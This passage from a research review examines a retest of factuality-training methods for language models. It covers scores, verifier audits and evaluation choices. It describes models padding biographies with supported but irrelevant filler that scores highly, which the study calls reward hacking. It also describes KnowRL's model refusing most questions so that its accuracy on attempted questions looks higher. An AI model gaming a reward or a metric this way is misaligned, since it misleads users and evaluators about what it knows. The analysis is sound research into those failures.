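| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 0.036 | 10.1 | 9.7 |

Only two of these figures are significantly better than the starting model's. One is FAITH's filtered precision on biographies, which reflects answers of about three words, compared with an average of 274 for the starting model. FAITH's supervised stage trains on short reference answers, and the model's answers had already shrunk to three words before reinforcement learning began. Answers that short have little room for errors, but they also give the reader little information, as their F1@20 of 0.036 shows.

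The other is FactGRPO's filtered F1@20 on biographies, which is 0.017 higher than the starting model's. FactGRPO makes fewer supported claims than the starting model, so the gain does not come from giving more information. The gain also stops being significant if K rises from 20 to 23, the median claim count once this run joins the pool of models. Reinforcement learning probably didn't cause the gain, because F1@20 before the relevance check rose from 0.370 for the starting model to 0.394 after FactGRPO's supervised stage, then fell to 0.383 after the full training.

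The short tasks were 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a difficult set of factual questions, and 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO's accuracy was 18 points lower than the starting model's, and FAITH's was 25 points lower. Again, nearly all of the change came from the supervised stage. The later training changed each method's accuracy by at most 0.7 points on either task.

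Amatya and colleagues also scored every model's answers with every method's reward. FLAME's reward scored the starting model's answers higher than FLAME's own. FactGRPO's reward scored FactGRPO's answers highest, but only because all the others failed its format check. If training did little to raise a model's score on its own reward, that model can provide only limited evidence about how the reward is exploited.

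### Filler before and after training

Filler claims, which are supported but do not address the question, appeared in 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies from each method that wrote long answers. FactGRPO had the lowest count, at 178 (36%).

One of its answers shows how highly filler can score. Asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the policy replied that it wasn't sure it had any information about him. It then explained that garden designers plan gardens with the climate and soil in mind, named three well-known ones, and apologized for knowing nothing about Suarez. The answer's smoothed precision was 0.93, the score of an answer with 13 supported claims and no unsupported ones. The average FactGRPO biography had a precision of 34%.

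Other answers covered a different subject with a similar name. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the policy gave facts about the Shaolin Temple, and the answer scored 0.84. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it described Rangi as a singer and gave a short biography of the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa, which scored 0.67.

These examples come from a first run without the relevance judge. Amatya and colleagues then repeated the training with the full reward, and filler still raised the score. The judge can add at most 0.1, so even a biography that won its comparison would need a smoothed precision above 0.83 to outscore the Suarez answer.

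Amatya and colleagues describe this as reward hacking. They show that filler raises the reward, but not that training taught the model to write it. On biographies, the relevance check lowered precision by 6.8 points for the starting model, more than the 4.1 to 5.9 points for the trained models with long answers. FactGRPO's reward also barely changed in the first run, averaging 0.704 over the first 80 steps and 0.718 over the last 80.

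The only hint of an increase is on general requests, where the check lowered FactGRPO's precision by 15.3 points, compared with 12.7 for the starting model and 11.1 to 12.1 for FLAME, FactAlign and KnowRL. It removed a quarter of FactGRPO's supported claims and a fifth of the starting model's. The study reports no significance test for that difference. The falling win rates in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' longer runs are still better evidence that training on claim scores can produce padding.

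VeriScore also did not penalize repetition. It twice extracted the claim that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader from a FactAlign biography of her, with a different article each time, and counted both versions as supported. Core would merge such a pair. In another biography, VeriScore counted bare song titles as supported claims.

### Refusals and answers without claims

Amatya and colleagues tested KnowRL's released model and its starting model on 500 SimpleQA questions. The released model appears almost three times as accurate as the starting model, but the measure excludes questions that a model refused to answer.

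| Model | Refused | Attempted | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2% | 449 | 9 | 440 | 2.00% |
| KnowRL, released model | 93.0% | 35 | 2 | 33 | 5.71% |

The higher accuracy is based on two correct answers in 35 attempts. If the model's true accuracy on attempted questions had stayed at 2%, it would have had about a 15% chance of getting at least two right. Correct answers fell from 1.8% to 0.4% of all 500 questions.

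The refusals may be worthwhile, since the model gave 407 fewer wrong answers and only seven fewer right ones. A user who would be misled by a wrong answer might prefer that trade. But reporting this gain in caution as a gain in accuracy makes it look as if the model knows more.

In the April 2026 revision of *KnowRL*, accuracy on attempted questions rises from 2.09% to 2.81%, while refusals rise from 20.3% to 40.7%. The share of all questions answered correctly stays at about 1.7%, so the whole gain in accuracy comes from attempting fewer questions.

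FLAME showed a milder version on the shared SimpleQA test. It attempted 149 questions instead of 188 and got 32 right instead of 34, which raised its accuracy on attempted questions from 18.1% to 21.5%. FAITH had the opposite problem in its original setup. It almost never refused, although its reward gives credit for appropriate refusals and its own estimator classed 17% to 56% of questions as unknown, depending on the dataset.

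Long-form precision has a similar loophole when an answer contains no claims. Amatya and colleagues give such answers a precision of zero. Leaving them out would raise FAITH's precision on general requests from 10.1% to 78.1% and rank it first, although it is the least informative model. The ratio of those two figures implies that only about one in eight of its answers contained a claim.

### What a change of evidence does to the ranking

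Checking the biography claims against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search lowered the starting model's precision from 35.1% to 14.0%, and precision fell by about as much for the other models with long answers. Wikipedia supported two fifths of the claims that web search supported, and few that web search did not.

The order of the methods also changed. FLAME and FactGRPO moved from just below the starting model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was significant. The relevance check had also moved both above the starting model, but by small margins. A likely reason is that an article about a particular garden designer rarely covers what garden designers do in general, so checking against it also removes much of the filler. Using this check to remedy padding would also withhold credit from many relevant facts that the article leaves out.

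Other choices in the pipeline matter almost as much. Two scoring runs on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. The starting model's F1@K on biographies falls from 0.442 to 0.331 as K rises from 5 to 29, a larger change than any difference between the methods with long answers. Replacing GPT-4o as the judge of short answers changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels, although FactGRPO and FAITH still came out far behind.

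### What the human audit implies

Human checks of claim verifiers are rare because they are expensive. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not run one, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer. Amatya and colleagues audited 300 claims, half of which VeriScore had accepted, and the two annotators judged that 24 were not claims.

The audit's main figures, 97% of acceptances correct and 65% of rejections, are not the false-accept and false-reject rates themselves, which are shares of the claims that deserved rejection or acceptance. Applying the audit's figures to the starting model's average biography gives a rough estimate of those rates:

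| | Evidence supports the claim | Evidence does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore accepts | 11.6 | 0.4 | 12.0 |
| VeriScore rejects | 5.5 | 10.1 | 15.6 |
| Total | 17.1 | 10.5 | 27.6 |

The false-accept rate is then 0.4/10.5, or about 3%, and the false-reject rate is 5.5/17.1, or about 32%. VeriScore would credit 43% of the claims when the evidence supports 62%. The estimate is rough because the sample included general requests and the calculation leaves out claims on which the annotators disagreed. They agreed on only 78% of the claims both had judged.

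At these rates, a supported claim has about a 68% chance of earning credit and an unsupported one about 3%. The training signal would be weaker, but on average it would still favor supported claims. However, reinforcement learning had hardly changed the models that produced the audited answers, so the 3% is weak evidence of the rate for a policy that has learned which false claims pass.

The annotators also judged claims only against the search results they were shown. VeriScore was therefore marked correct if it rejected a true claim because the search found nothing about it, or accepted a false claim because a web page repeated it. The audit measures how well VeriScore checks claims against its search results, but misses errors caused by missing or false results.

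The relevance check had a similar imbalance. Among claims on which the annotators agreed, 99% of those it kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant. The fall in precision after filtering is therefore an upper bound on the effect of filler. If the same 45% error rate held for all removals, the true effect would be about 2 to 4 points on biographies and 6 to 8 on general requests. The annotators were told to choose "irrelevant" when unsure, so a more generous standard would reduce these estimates further.

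If used in a training reward, this check would let little filler through but would remove almost as many relevant claims as irrelevant ones. Song and colleagues found a similar weakness in SAFE's relevance check, in a much smaller sample. Training with either check would give a policy an incentive to leave out relevant details that the check tends to misjudge.

### How far the retest counts against the methods

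Of the five methods, FactGRPO got the weakest test. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number, and trained a small adapter instead of updating the whole model as the original team had. They say their result describes FactGRPO at a tenth of its training budget, not the method in general. Padding that appears only after thousands of steps would not have shown up in their run.

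However, a shorter run cannot explain the entire gap. In Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' study, the supervised stage alone raised biography precision from 25.9% to 36.5%. In the shared benchmark, the same stage with the same released examples raised it only from 35.1% to 35.3%. The same starting model scored about nine points higher in the benchmark, perhaps because the two studies used different sets of names and ran their searches at different times.

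The shared benchmark also departs from FLAME's design, which calls for training a model on its own answers. The supervised examples here came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and from people, so FLAME's failure to improve the smaller model is weak evidence against the original design.

Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once on the shared benchmark, so the study cannot show how much the results vary between training runs. Its significance tests account for variation between prompts, which is a separate source of error. A difference of one or two points between two trained models could disappear or reverse if both were trained again.
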